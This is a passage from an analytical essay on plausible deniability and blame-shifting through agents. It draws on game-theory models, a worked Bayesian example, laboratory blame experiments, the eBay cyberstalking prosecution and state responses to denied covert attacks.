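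Voters can even benefit from not knowing who decided. *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a politician and a bureaucrat who both know which of two policies is right for the circumstances. Each proposes one, and if they disagree, the bureaucrat's proposal wins with a fixed probability. Voters see only the resulting policy before they reelect or replace the politician. Either official may be "bad", meaning that he profits from one of the policies (a tax cut for the rich, say) whatever the circumstances. A good politician may then avoid that policy even when it is right, so as not to look corrupt. Good politicians stop doing this if the bureaucrat has enough influence, but too much influence would expose voters to bad bureaucrats, so a moderate amount can be best for voters. This is a reason for caution about limiting officials' influence in general, but the politicians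 in this model are trying to look honest, not using an official to do something voters would punish.

### What an audience infers from an unexplained success

An audience can also blame a leader when it has no direct evidence. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) modeled a leader who wants some result abroad, such as the fall of a hostile government, and an audience that objects to secret means of getting it. The audience may be voters, a legislature or other states. It wants to reward a scrupulous leader and punish an unscrupulous one, not to punish covert operations for their own sake, and it starts out believing that the leader is probably scrupulous.

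The leader knows his own type. He then learns privately how well a public measure, such as sanctions, would work, and how great the drawbacks of a covert operation would be for him. He can choose either, both or neither, but a scrupulous leader always finds the drawbacks of the covert operation too great. The policy can succeed by luck even if he does nothing. If he ran a covert operation, it comes to light with a fixed probability, which Joseph and Malis call the level of transparency. The audience sees any public measure, the outcome and any direct evidence of covert action, and then rewards or punishes him. He gains from success and from a reward, and loses something for each measure he takes.

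When transparency is high, no leader risks a covert operation. If the hostile government falls anyway, the audience attributes this to luck and punishes no one. At intermediate levels, an unscrupulous leader sometimes takes the risk. When transparency is low, covert action is so tempting, and so rarely leaves evidence, that the audience stops giving leaders the benefit of the doubt. When a hostile government falls with no visible cause, the audience punishes the leader as if it had caught him.

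An unscrupulous leader can protect himself with a *cover story*, a public measure that he privately expects to be ineffective. If the covert operation succeeds, he credits the public measure. This works only because the audience cannot tell whether the measure was any good. But until the outcome is known, a public measure makes the audience more suspicious of him.

Joseph and Malis's main case is Guatemala. In August 1953 Eisenhower authorized a CIA operation to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz, and the agency set out to train and arm 480 Guatemalans under Castillo Armas, a former coup plotter. Arbenz resigned in June 1954. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, had warned that many Latin Americans "would see the hand of the US in any uprising", even one it had not sponsored. Yet the administration kept drawing attention to Guatemala. It put an anticommunist resolution first on the agenda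 of an inter-American conference and imposed a naval blockade after Arbenz bought arms from Czechoslovakia. When Congress later asked about covert involvement, the American ambassador pointed to the naval patrol and to diplomacy through "legal and established channels".

The evidence that officials planned these measures as cover is mixed. Wisner did not explain in his memorandum how more public action would reduce suspicion, and he argued for going ahead without it. In the following weeks, however, his staff urged official approaches to the presidents of Nicaragua and Honduras while maintaining the "fiction" that Washington had no connection with the operation. The administration might also have tried everything at once simply because it wanted Arbenz gone. Joseph and Malis reply that some of the public pressure looked likely to backfire. A CIA document warned that harsh speeches by American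 officials could be counterproductive, and the *New York Times* reported that the outcry over the Czechoslovak arms had rallied Guatemalans behind their government.

This model doesn't include a subordinate, but an agent with a reputation for acting alone could serve the same purpose as a useless public measure, because both give the audience another explanation for what happened.

### A worked example

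The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A principal wants a hostile act in half of all situations, and in those situations he gains 10 from it. An order leaks with probability 0.5, and he then loses 20 because the audience holds him fully responsible. If no order leaks, his loss is 20 times the probability the audience assigns to his having given one, so at a probability of 0.2 he loses 0.2 × 20 = 4.

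Before the act, the audience puts the probability of an order at 0.2. It expects an agent with an order to act for certain, and an agent without one to act with probability *r* = 0.5. Now suppose that the act happens and nobody finds an order. Either the principal gave an order that stayed hidden, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or the agent acted without one, which had a probability of 0.8*r* = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the audience's belief in an order is the hidden-order share of the total:

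*p* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8*r*) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

If the principal orders the act when he wants it, he gains 10. He expects to lose 0.5 × 20 = 10 from a possible leak and another 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2 from suspicion when nothing leaks. His expected payoff from ordering is therefore 10 − 10 − 2 = −2, so he would not order it.

Suppose instead that he has an agent who acts unbidden. This agent reads the principal's wishes well but imperfectly. He acts in 90 percent of the situations in which the principal wants the act and in 10 percent of those in which he does not, and an unwanted act costs the principal 10. There is no order to leak, so the principal suffers only from suspicion, which costs him 20*p* each time. Averaged over all situations, the agent is worth:

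0.45 × (10 − 20*p*) + 0.05 × (−10 − 20*p*) = 4 − 10*p*

When *p* is 0.2, that is 2. The principal would not have ordered the act in any situation, but he gains from an agent who commits it in half of them.

The audience's starting belief of 0.2 is an assumption. An audience that knew the principal's payoffs could work out that he would not give orders. Its suspicion would then fall to zero, and the agent would be worth 4 to him. An audience that cares only about orders therefore cannot stop him by reasoning more carefully, because he truthfully denies giving one.

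The principal's preference also depends on how often orders leak, and he would rather give orders if he can hide them well. If orders leaked only one time in ten, and the audience's starting belief stayed the same, *p* would rise to about 0.31, because the absence of a leaked order would be weaker evidence of innocence. But giving orders would be worth about 2.4 in each situation where he wanted the act, or 1.2 averaged over all situations, compared with 0.9 for the unbidden agent.

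### Agents with a reputation for acting alone

The principal's gain depends on *r*, how often the audience believes the agent acts without orders. Only *r* varies in the table, while the agent's actual behavior stays the same.

| How often the audience thinks the agent acts without orders | Its belief in an order when none is found (*p*) | Average value of the agent to the principal |
|---|---|---|
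| 50 percent | 0.20 | 2 |
| About 19 percent | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 0.71 | −3.1 |

An agent is therefore poor cover if everyone thinks he is obedient, even if he did act alone. Deniability is also weak when everyone believes the principal is in control. Wisner faced this problem, because if Latin Americans saw Washington behind any uprising, it hardly mattered whether the rebels had needed its help. A principal who wants deniability has a reason to work with zealots and unruly militias, and to let people know that he cannot manage them. The example leaves out the harm this admission does him at home, which Eisenhower thought too great when he took responsibility for the U-2.

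A principal can benefit from an agent's reputation for acting without orders even if the agent doesn't deserve it. In Guatemala, according to a history that Joseph and Malis quote, Castillo Armas had "showed little inclination to launch his revolution without Agency support". But the commentator Harsch wrote in 1954 that covert American action had proved unnecessary, because there was "a bona fide native movement". He may have given Washington the benefit of the doubt more because he thought the rebels would have rebelled anyway than because of its public diplomacy.

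Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026) reached a related conclusion about hidden messages in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*. In their model, a sender, a receiver and an outside observer all see some public news. The sender's message is uninformative to the observer, but the receiver knows how it relates to the news and can learn from the two together. The observer then sees the receiver's action, which is deniable if someone with preferences the observer considers possible could sensibly have taken it based on the public news alone.

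Their example is Martha Stewart, the American businesswoman, who sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone shortly before bad news about it came out. She said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. That would have explained the sale without any private tip, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that she had made up the agreement.

The receiver has this protection because the observer does not know her preferences exactly. An investor who sells early may have had a tip or may just be nervous. But when the public news points clearly in one direction, a hidden message can deniably change only how strongly the receiver responds. It cannot deniably make her do the opposite of what she would have done by default. Cheng and colleagues had investors and whistleblowers in mind. If their result carries over to a sponsor and a militia, the sponsor could safely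 signal for an attack after a provocation that might have led the militia to attack anyway, but an attack just after good news about peace talks would be much harder to explain.

### What the principal gives up

An agent who acts on his own judgment sometimes gets the principal's wishes wrong. In the worked example, an agent who read those wishes perfectly would be worth 3 to the principal on average, and mistakes reduce that to 2. Missed opportunities account for 0.3 of the loss and unwanted acts for 0.7, since an unwanted act does harm and also brings suspicion on the principal. The principal still gains because the agent is right nine times out of ten. If the agent were right only 70 percent of the time, both in acting and in holding back, his value to the principal would fall to zero.

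The loss also grows with the harm a mistake can do. Suppose an unwanted act did the principal 50 units of harm instead of 10, perhaps because it risked a war. He would then gain nothing from the agent, even though such mistakes happen in only 5 percent of situations. An agent who acts without orders is therefore more useful for small, repeatable acts than for acts that could bring disaster.

A principal could try to train the agent by telling him after each act whether it was welcome, but a message of approval can leak as easily as an order, and even a reprimand proves that the principal knew what the agent was doing. If the principal stays silent to protect himself, the agent has to keep guessing. Reagan's aides were confident they understood him, but they made promises to Iranian representatives that dismayed him when he learned of them.

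The principal needs an agent who shares his aims closely enough to guess them, but the audience must believe the agent would have acted for his own reasons. These needs can also conflict, because if the agent's acts always suit the principal, people will eventually become suspicious, even if there was never an order. Occasional acts that embarrass the principal make the agent's independence more believable, so the agent's mistakes have some benefit to the principal, though the example does not include it.

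### Agents whom the other side is meant to notice

Game theorists have long studied a different reason to choose an agent more aggressive than oneself, which is to make a threat believable. The other side will ignore a threat if the person making it would rather back down than carry it out, but has to take it seriously if the decision belongs to someone who would enjoy carrying it out. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes extortionists who use thugs to collect their money and governments that conspicuously hand authority to a military commander "of known motivation".

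In a numerical example from Schelling, with names added for the moves, a rival can press a demand or hold back, and the principal then stands firm or gives way. If the rival presses, the principal gets 1 by giving way and 0 by standing firm, so he gives way, and the rival collects 5. Knowing this, the rival presses. If the principal instead irrevocably hands his decision to a third party who always does better by standing firm, pressing would get the rival only 2, while holding back gets him 3. The rival therefore holds back, and the principal receives 5. Even if the principal has to pay the third party 2, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he would get by deciding for himself.

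This depends on the rival knowing about the arrangement. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that a contract outsiders cannot see does not commit a principal in the same way if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and a contract can solve the usual problems between them. He also pointed out that these conditions typically fail. The terms a principal uses to motivate an agent or share risk with him may then commit the principal as a side effect, even when outsiders cannot see them. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) likewise described cases where unseen delegation still helps, depending on such things as whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the parties might meet again, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

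Schelling's commander and the deniable agent are both useful only if outsiders know their temperament, but the principal wants outsiders to draw opposite conclusions from it. With the commander, the principal wants the rival to see that he chose a hawk and can no longer overrule him. If that succeeds, the rival gives way and the commander never has to fight. With the deniable agent, the principal gains when the agent acts, and he wants outsiders to think he had nothing to do with it. It would be hard to use one person for both purposes, since a leader who has advertised an appointment as a threat can hardly claim to be surprised when the appointee carries it out.

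Schelling also saw that people can gain by avoiding communication. A motorist who ignores a policeman's signal is insubordinate, but one who avoids looking at the policeman may seem merely stupid, which gives the policeman less reason to ticket him. Children also avoid a parent's warning glance, and adults are good at "not requesting the permission they suspect would be denied". If they were explicitly refused and went ahead anyway, the person in authority would have to take notice. Poindexter said he expected approval, but he did not ask for it either.

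### Punishing the choice of agent

An audience that finds no order can still ask why the principal employed this particular agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, worked out how much outsiders can learn from the fact alone that someone has hired a delegate. In their simplest example, one player offers another a split of six dollars, keeping either five or one. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. She would accept one dollar rather than nothing, so the first player offers her one.

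She can do better by hiring an agent whose contract rewards refusing a low offer. If the first player sees the contract, he makes the high offer. If he sees only that she has hired someone, he cannot be sure of the terms, but they are presumably tough, because she would have no reason to pay an agent to accept a dollar she could have accepted herself. So he makes the high offer anyway. Koçkesen and Ok showed that this reasoning extends to many other games, provided that hiring is cheap enough and that players interpret an unexpected hire as a deliberate choice rather than a mistake.

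An audience can reason the same way about a hostile act. A principal who employs someone with a long record of unauthorized attacks probably had some use for the attacks. The inference is strong in Koçkesen and Ok's model because they assume that the agent knows no more than the principal and has no job except to make decisions. In practice, most agents also do other work. Every president needs a national security adviser, so Poindexter's appointment did not by itself reveal what Reagan wanted from him. Fox and Jordan's legislator has a similar excuse when he hands a decision to an expert. A principal can more easily defend choosing an agent who has a respectable job to do, so such an agent may provide better cover than one known for unauthorized attacks.

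The principal's excuse becomes weaker after the agent has acted once. If he keeps the agent on, he can no longer claim that he was unaware of the danger, and if he rewards the agent, the audience has reason to think he was pleased. The agent's reputation for acting alone protected the principal from the suspicion that he gave an order, but it now counts against him, because he cannot cite it without admitting that he employs someone who often acts without orders.

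This matters especially to an audience like Joseph and Malis's, which wants to know what kind of leader it is dealing with. It could reasonably decide that a scrupulous leader would have dismissed the agent, and punish a leader who did not, without knowing whether he gave an order. But it could misjudge the leader, who might keep an unruly commander because he fears a mutiny or because no one else can hold a front together.

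The penalty does not have to be severe to work. In the worked example, the unbidden agent acts in half of all situations and is worth 2 on average. Suppose the audience still suspects a hidden order but also imposes a penalty of 4 each time the agent acts, because the principal employed or kept him. This penalty is only a fifth of the one for full responsibility, yet it would reduce the agent's average value to zero. If the audience held the principal fully responsible whatever he had ordered, which lawyers call *strict liability*, the agent's value would fall to −6, and the principal would want to restrain or replace him.

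Full responsibility treats a principal whose agent defied him like one who gave the order. The smaller penalty also falls on innocent principals, but they lose little if their agents rarely act without orders. A principal whose agent did so in only 5 percent of situations would lose an average of 0.2 to the penalty, a tenth of what the principal in the example would lose.

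## Whether people who delegate harm escape blame

In those models, a principal benefits when an agent acts without orders because the audience then punishes the principal less. Economists have tested a simpler case, in which the principal openly hands the decision to someone else. In the main experiment, the principal escaped most of the punishment, and several later studies found the same pattern in other settings. But people are less forgiving when they notice someone trying to shift blame.

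### Handing over the choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, whom economists call the *dictator*, could choose a fair split of five points each. He could also choose an unfair split, which gave nine points each to himself and a second player and one point each to the other two, the receivers. Or he could hand the choice to the second player, the delegate, who then had to make it.

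One of the two receivers could then punish the other players by giving up one of his own points to take away up to seven of theirs, divided among them however he chose. Bartling and Fischbacher asked both receivers beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, which showed how people would treat even choices that few players actually made. Everyone knew the rules, and the receivers could make their punishment depend on who had chosen the split.

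The table gives the average number of points that receivers took. The last two rows come from variants of the experiment with other students.

| What happened | From the dictator | From the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| He delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| He delegated and the delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
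| He left it to a die, which came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| He could not choose the unfair split himself, and the delegate chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Receivers mostly punished whoever made the final choice. When a dictator delegated and the second player chose an unfair split, the dictator still bore about a quarter of the punishment. He lost more than the second player did when the dictator made the unfair choice himself. That makes sense, since the second player had no say in that case, while a dictator who delegated could have guaranteed a fair split.

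Many dictators seem to have expected this. When the receivers had no power to punish, 17 percent of dictators delegated and about two-thirds chose the unfair split themselves. When the receivers could punish, 56 percent delegated and only 17 percent chose the unfair split themselves. Avoiding punishment cannot explain why some dictators delegated even when the receivers could not punish. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that some people wanted the extra money without having to think of themselves as greedy.

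Delegating also earned dictators the most on average. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 if he chose the fair split himself and 4.73 if he chose the unfair one. Delegating carried very little risk, because even when the delegate chose the fair split, the dictator kept about 4.76 points, roughly what he would have had by making either choice himself. When the delegate chose the unfair split, the dictator kept about 7.69.

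Delegation did not leave the receivers noticeably worse off. In a version with punishment but no delegation, 38 percent of dictators chose the unfair split. With delegation, 39 percent of groups ended up with it. So in this experiment delegation mainly changed who took the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher cite earlier work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation did lead to more unfair outcomes, because the dictator felt less responsible and the delegate felt he was just carrying out orders.

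When another 96 students played the game ten times, in new groups each round, the receivers did not learn to punish delegating dictators more. The dictators did delegate more often, in 53 percent of cases in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five. Changing the groups every round makes this weaker evidence about political leaders, because voters can watch the same president for years and notice if his aides keep doing things he says he did not know about.

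### Responsibility as a share of the risk

To explain what the receivers were punishing, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people hold a player responsible for harm according to how much his move raised the chance of it. If several players raised the chance, each is responsible for his share of the total increase. A player who did not raise the chance has no responsibility, and no one is responsible if the harm does not occur.

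The choices in the main experiment show how this works. Before anyone moved, the chance of an unfair split was about 0.39, because 17 percent of dictators chose it themselves and another 22 percent delegated to someone who did. Once a dictator delegated, the chance was 0.40, the proportion of delegates who were unfair. When the delegate chose the unfair split, it became 1. The dictator's share of the increase is therefore

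(0.40 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.02

and the delegate's is the remaining 0.98. Bartling and Fischbacher got the same figures when they used other students' guesses about how people had played.

This measure of responsibility explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment. The inequality of the result explained 21 percent on its own, and the unkindness of each player's choice, given what he could expect to follow from it, explained 29 percent. Together, those two explained 37 percent. But the responsibility measure understates how much receivers blamed the dictator. It assigns him 2 percent of the responsibility for what his delegate did, while receivers gave him a quarter of the punishment. They apparently blamed him for giving up a guaranteed fair result, even though this hardly changed the odds of an unfair one compared with what an average dictator would have done.

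The die tested whether blame can shift to something that nobody can sensibly punish. It had a 40 percent chance of producing the unfair split, about the same as a human delegate. A dictator who rolled it and got the unfair split lost 2.98 points. That was much more than he would have lost by delegating to a person, but less than the 4.64 points that a dictator in that variant lost by choosing unfairly himself. The responsibility measure ignores chance events, so it assigns a dictator full responsibility if rolling the die made the unfair split more likely. Half of the students who guessed how others had played expected dictators who kept the choice to be unfair more than 40 percent of the time, so they thought rolling the die made the unfair split less likely. Experimenters have since put AI systems in the delegate's place.

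The same formula gives a very different result if the principal picks the agent. Suppose a dictator in the same game could choose a delegate known to be unfair 90 percent of the time. His share of the responsibility would be (0.90 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.84. By this measure, a principal who knowingly employs a zealot is responsible for most of what the zealot does, even if he never gives an order. But nobody in Zurich had this choice, because the experimenters assigned the roles at random.

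The variant in the last row of the table came a little closer. Dictators could choose the fair split or delegate, so delegating was their only way to get the unfair one, and 78 percent did it. Receivers had more reason to suspect the motives of dictators who delegated, but they took only slightly more from them than in the main experiment, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They did take less from the delegates. Koçkesen and Ok's players infer what a principal wants from her decision to hire an agent, but these receivers seem to have inferred much less from the decision to delegate.

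### Powerless agents and unwelcome messengers

People who delegate harm can escape some blame even when the delegate has no fair option. In a follow-up experiment, the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits, so a dictator who delegated had already ruled out a fair result. Receivers still punished these dictators less than those who chose an unfair split directly, and the delegating dictators earned more. The delegates received extra punishment although they could not make the result fair. When the intermediary could only trigger a random draw between the unfair splits, receivers did not punish him more than if the dictator had chosen.

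Bartling and Fischbacher describe a similar result from an experiment by Coffman. A dictator could keep $10 that he might have shared with a recipient, or take the $10 from an intermediary, who would then have nothing to pass on. The recipient got nothing either way, but punishers were easier on the dictator when he went through the intermediary. They could punish only him, so his distance from the recipient was enough to reduce his punishment.

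Hill (2015) pointed out in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* that someone who takes more than an equal share of an experimenter's money in these games has not clearly done anything immoral, and that a player who deducts points may not be expressing blame. Hill therefore gave people short descriptions of legislators who left a policy decision to a government agency, and asked them directly how much each side was to blame. They blamed these legislators significantly less than legislators who acted directly, even when the agency could not have changed the result. So the pattern does not depend on points, though readers of a hypothetical case have nothing at stake and may think less carefully than voters whom a policy has hurt.

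Delegation can also increase punishment. In *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018), the dictator always made the decision, but either the dictator or a spokesperson announced it. When a spokesperson announced an unfair split and blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the spokesperson and the dictator more often and more heavily than when the dictator announced it. The difference arose because spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while dictators were more likely to explain why the split was necessary. Receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to avoid blame.

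The second player in the Zurich game made the decision, whereas Garofalo and Rott's spokesperson only delivered someone else's. A leader who sends an aide to apologize for the leader's own decision should therefore expect little protection, and may make matters worse. This has some bearing on disavowals too, since a disavowal is also a message about who is to blame, and listeners may react to the attempt to shift blame as well as to the facts. But Garofalo and Rott's experiment did not include a leader who blamed an agent for acting without authority, so it does not show how people would respond to one.

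Hiring outsiders often protects the principal from blame less than the laboratory games would suggest. Knight and Goldstein (2026), in *Ambiguous Actorhood*, cite research finding that people kept blaming politicians for poor public services after private contractors took over. Other studies they cite found that the public tends to blame large firms for what their suppliers do, especially when the two are closely connected. Protesters held Nike responsible for conditions in factories it did not own. People may see a supplier as part of the firm it works for, or they may think the firm has enough power to insist on better behavior.

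### Firms that are hard to see clearly

Knight and Goldstein thought firms might escape more blame when outsiders cannot easily tell who owns or controls what. In March 2025 they gave 802 American adults a made-up news article about Fincorp, a financial company involved in tax evasion through overseas havens. In one version Fincorp was a single firm. In another a subsidiary had evaded the tax, and in a third a joint venture that had a complicated structure and included Fincorp had done so. They also varied whether the tax authorities were investigating Fincorp or the other company.

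On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated Fincorp's blame at 4.62 when it acted alone, 4.22 when a subsidiary was involved, and 3.94 when a joint venture was involved. Even when the authorities were investigating Fincorp itself, its score was 4.27 with the subsidiary and 4.09 with the joint venture. As the structure became more complicated, people also found it harder to tell who was responsible and were less likely to think that Fincorp had planned or controlled the evasion.

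Knight and Goldstein conclude that complicated structures reduce blame overall, rather than just moving it to the other companies. The subsidiary's score was 4.31, also lower than the single firm's. Averaged over all the companies in the article, blame fell by 0.36 points in the subsidiary version and 0.73 in the joint-venture version. These drops equal 0.54 and 1.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers usually differ), which Knight and Goldstein call a moderate and a large effect.

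That conclusion is a little strong, because it treats an average as a total. With a subsidiary, people gave two companies more than four points each, instead of giving one company 4.62. Whether that counts as less blame depends on whether blame can be added across companies, which we can't tell from the scale. The fall in Fincorp's own score is better evidence, but the public may not be mistaken there, since a company that is one partner in a joint venture may have less control over what the venture does.

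Fincorp's scores also never fell much below four out of five, so it was far from escaping blame. Knight and Goldstein suspect the effect is larger outside the laboratory, where news reports may leave out the connections between companies, but say it may be weaker when a crime has identifiable victims. Tax evasion harms the public in general, and people may try harder to find a culprit when someone has terrorized a particular family.

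All of these experiments leave out much of what makes an agent who acts without orders useful. In most of them, the principal openly handed the choice to the delegate and the punishers knew it, so they never had to work out from incomplete evidence whether there had been an order. Nobody chose an agent because he was likely to act unasked, and no agent had to guess what his principal wanted. Giving no order might protect a principal more than open delegation does, since he has done nothing that anyone can see, or less, if his agent's behavior looks too convenient. Students and survey respondents may also be poor guides to how states respond when a rival's proxy attacks them.

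### eBay and the newsletter

In August 2019, eBay employees harassed and stalked Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, who ran EcommerceBytes, a newsletter for online sellers. eBay executives had complained angrily about the newsletter for months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, its charging document against eBay, the employees who carried out the harassment had seen some of those complaints.

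Prosecutors referred to the executives by number and job. Executive 1 was Devin Wenig, the chief executive; Executive 2 was Steve Wymer, the communications chief; and Executive 3 was Wendy Jones, a senior vice president. Jim Baugh, who ran eBay's security department, reported to Jones. In April or May 2019, Baugh told analysts on his staff that they would write Ina Steiner an anonymous threatening letter, but nobody sent it.

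On May 21, Steiner reported that Wenig had commissioned a pub on eBay's corporate campus. Ten days later, Jones told Wymer that Baugh had brought her some ideas and that she had told him to "stand down and leave it alone". Wymer replied that she was too kind, that she should tell Baugh to advise Wymer on the matter, and that Steiner needed "to be crushed". Jones answered that she had already told Baugh that Wymer would let him know if Wymer wanted him to go ahead, and Wymer replied with a thumbs-up.

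That exchange replaced a clear instruction to stop with an invitation to wait for Wymer's word. On June 7, Wymer forwarded Baugh some emails about the Steiners that eBay staff had collected for a public relations consultant. The same day, Baugh sent Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain on his staff, to Massachusetts to watch the couple. Gilbert wrote "Fidomaster", the Twitter name of an anonymous eBay critic, on their fence. Later that month the consultant suggested two lawful responses, promoting friendlier articles or closing the Steiners' eBay accounts, but the company did neither.

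On August 1, Wenig texted Wymer about Steiner's latest article: "If we are ever going to take her down..now is the time." Wymer answered "On it" and passed the message to Baugh. Baugh promised to start a "plan B" and Wymer to deal with any bad consequences. Six days later, Baugh asked Wymer whether he would be satisfied if Baugh could "neutralize" the website within two weeks. Wymer replied, "I want to see ashes. As long as it takes. Whatever it takes."

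Baugh showed such messages to his staff. According to the FBI, he told them he had "executive support" and stressed that they must keep the campaign secret (Lawrence, 2020). He told one subordinate, David Harville, that he had orders to "find and destroy". This claim calls for the same caution as Oliver North's claim to have discussed the diversion with Reagan, because Baugh needed his staff's help and a superior's authority made it easier to get. But unlike North, Baugh had written messages to show them.

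The staff sent the Steiners live insects, a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. They sent Ina Steiner threats from a fake Twitter account, published the couple's address, and advertised sexual encounters at their home. Baugh, Harville and an analyst flew to Massachusetts to follow them and tried to put a tracking device on their car. The team hoped to win the Steiners' good will and planned to offer them help against the harassment. After the couple noticed the surveillance and called the police, Baugh and his staff lied to investigators and destroyed evidence.

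Wymer asked Baugh for a result, and Baugh chose the means. In the messages that prosecutors quoted, Wymer did not mention insects, threats or surveillance. He may have been hinting, or he may not have thought about what a security department would do with such language. His promise to manage the fallout suggests he expected trouble, though that could have meant bad publicity. Wenig's link to Baugh was less direct. He texted the head of communications, whose job included dealing with hostile coverage, and nothing in the text's wording shows that he expected it to reach Baugh.

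Prosecutors won convictions against seven employees and contractors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign* (2024). Judges sentenced Baugh to 57 months in prison, Harville to 24, Philip Cooke to 18 and Stephanie Popp to 12. Stephanie Stockwell and Veronica Zea each received a year of home confinement, and Gilbert pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Wenig, Wymer or Jones.

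Wenig's spokesman said Wenig had "absolutely zero knowledge" of what the employees did (Insurance Journal, 2024). His lawyers said he had wanted only lawful action against the Steiners, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Law360's *EBay Stalking Victims Ask Why Feds Didn't Dig Deeper* reports that the Steiners publicly asked why prosecutors had not pursued anyone at the top of the company, and that David Steiner even supported defense requests for more evidence, hoping it would explain the decision.

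Prosecutors gave no reason for not charging Wenig, either in their announcement or in the list of considerations behind their agreement with the company. Most likely, they could not prove what he knew. The stalking charges concerned travel and messages intended to harass and intimidate, and a text about taking someone down does not by itself show that its author intended either. John Sims, a retired law professor, described the outcome to the San José Spotlight as "executive deniability", in which subordinates go to jail and the boss goes free.

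eBay itself could not use that defense. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which postponed the company's prosecution on condition that it kept to certain terms, eBay accepted that the law made it responsible for what its officers, employees and agents had done. It paid $3 million, the maximum fine for the six charges, and agreed to three years under an independent monitor. Prosecutors did not need to show that the chief executive had ordered anything.

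Prosecutors criticized how eBay had treated Wenig. The company had dismissed Wymer, but it let Wenig resign in September 2019, praised him publicly and paid him more than $40 million in severance. Prosecutors wrote that eBay had not publicly reprimanded him for his remarks about the Steiners or for the corporate culture that had permitted the crimes. It is also unclear whether his departure was a punishment, because the company attributed it only to "a number of considerations".

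The Steiners sued eBay and the executives in 2021. The parties reached a tentative settlement in February 2026 but could not complete it, and in June the couple asked the court to reopen the case. In July the parties settled for $55.7 million in compensation and charitable commitments, as Steiner (2026) announced in *EcommerceBytes Publishers Settle Lawsuit with eBay*. Willingham (2026) reported in *eBay will pay nearly $50 million* that the Steiners receive $48.7 million, with $46.15 million from eBay, $2 million from Wenig, $500,000 from Jones and $50,000 from Wymer. The remaining $7 million goes to charities, with $6 million from eBay and $1 million from Wenig.

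Wenig paid no fines in the criminal case, but he paid $3 million in the settlement, less than a tenth of his severance. Wymer, who had exchanged the most explicit messages with Baugh, paid the least of the three. The settlement ended the lawsuit before a trial, so no jury decided what Wenig had known or what he had meant by his text.

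## How states respond to attacks that a sponsor denies

The people in those experiments could punish a player or blame a company without worrying about retaliation. A government that answers an attack with force has to consider what the attacker will do next, and it has to justify itself to its own citizens and to other states. A sponsor's denial may therefore change how a government responds, even when the government is sure who the sponsor was.

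*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026) uses "deniability" to mean that the attacker has created the political conditions to deny its part, whether or not the target believes the denial. This differs from uncertainty, which concerns how confident the target is about who attacked it. In 2014, soldiers without insignia, nicknamed "little green men", appeared in Ukraine. Moscow denied that they were Russian, although hardly anyone doubted that they were.

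### Denials that few people believe

This situation is usually called *implausible deniability*, which Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, describe as action that is apparent but not acknowledged. They argue that many famous covert operations were like this, including the CIA's wars in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan. In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, nobody would suspect Britain, or at worst nobody could prove anything. In a deniable one, people probably would suspect Britain and might have some evidence, but ministers thought they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain was running a deniable operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen at about that time, and President Nasser of Egypt knew who was in charge of it, because he sent them a Christmas card.

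A denial can be useful even if it doesn't fool the target, because third states and voters may know less or prefer not to get involved. The target may also welcome the denial. If both governments keep up the fiction, each faces less public pressure to escalate. Cormac and Aldrich think this helped keep several Cold War confrontations from growing. They also cite February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and the lack of official acknowledgment helped defuse the crisis.

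In the earlier worked example, the principal's loss from suspicion depended only on how strongly the audience believed he had given an order. If Cormac and Aldrich are right, a denial can reduce the loss without changing what the target believes. A sponsor may even want the target to see through the denial, since a covert operation can't intimidate anyone who doesn't know where it came from. But Cormac and Aldrich warn that a sponsor who relies on rumor and ambiguity loses some control over the consequences and can increase tension in the long run.

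It is hard to tell from real cases how much a sponsor's denial affects the response. Iran denied involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities, though Saudi Arabia and the United States saw them as part of an Iranian campaign. According to *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, the political scientist Austin Carson attributed the lack of a tough military response to the absence of both conclusive evidence and a claim of responsibility. If he is right, uncertainty and deniability both mattered. The two governments may also have feared a war with Iran.

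Bloch and McManus isolated the effect of a denial in three survey experiments. Americans read a fictional report that Iran or Qatar had sunk American oil tankers, along with evidence of who was responsible. Participants who read that the country denied the attack were less willing to escalate than those who read that it admitted it, although the effect was much weaker when the evidence was overwhelming. Much of the effect came from people who became less sure that the accused country was guilty, which suggests that implausible denials work partly because some people find them credible.

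### What West Point cadets chose

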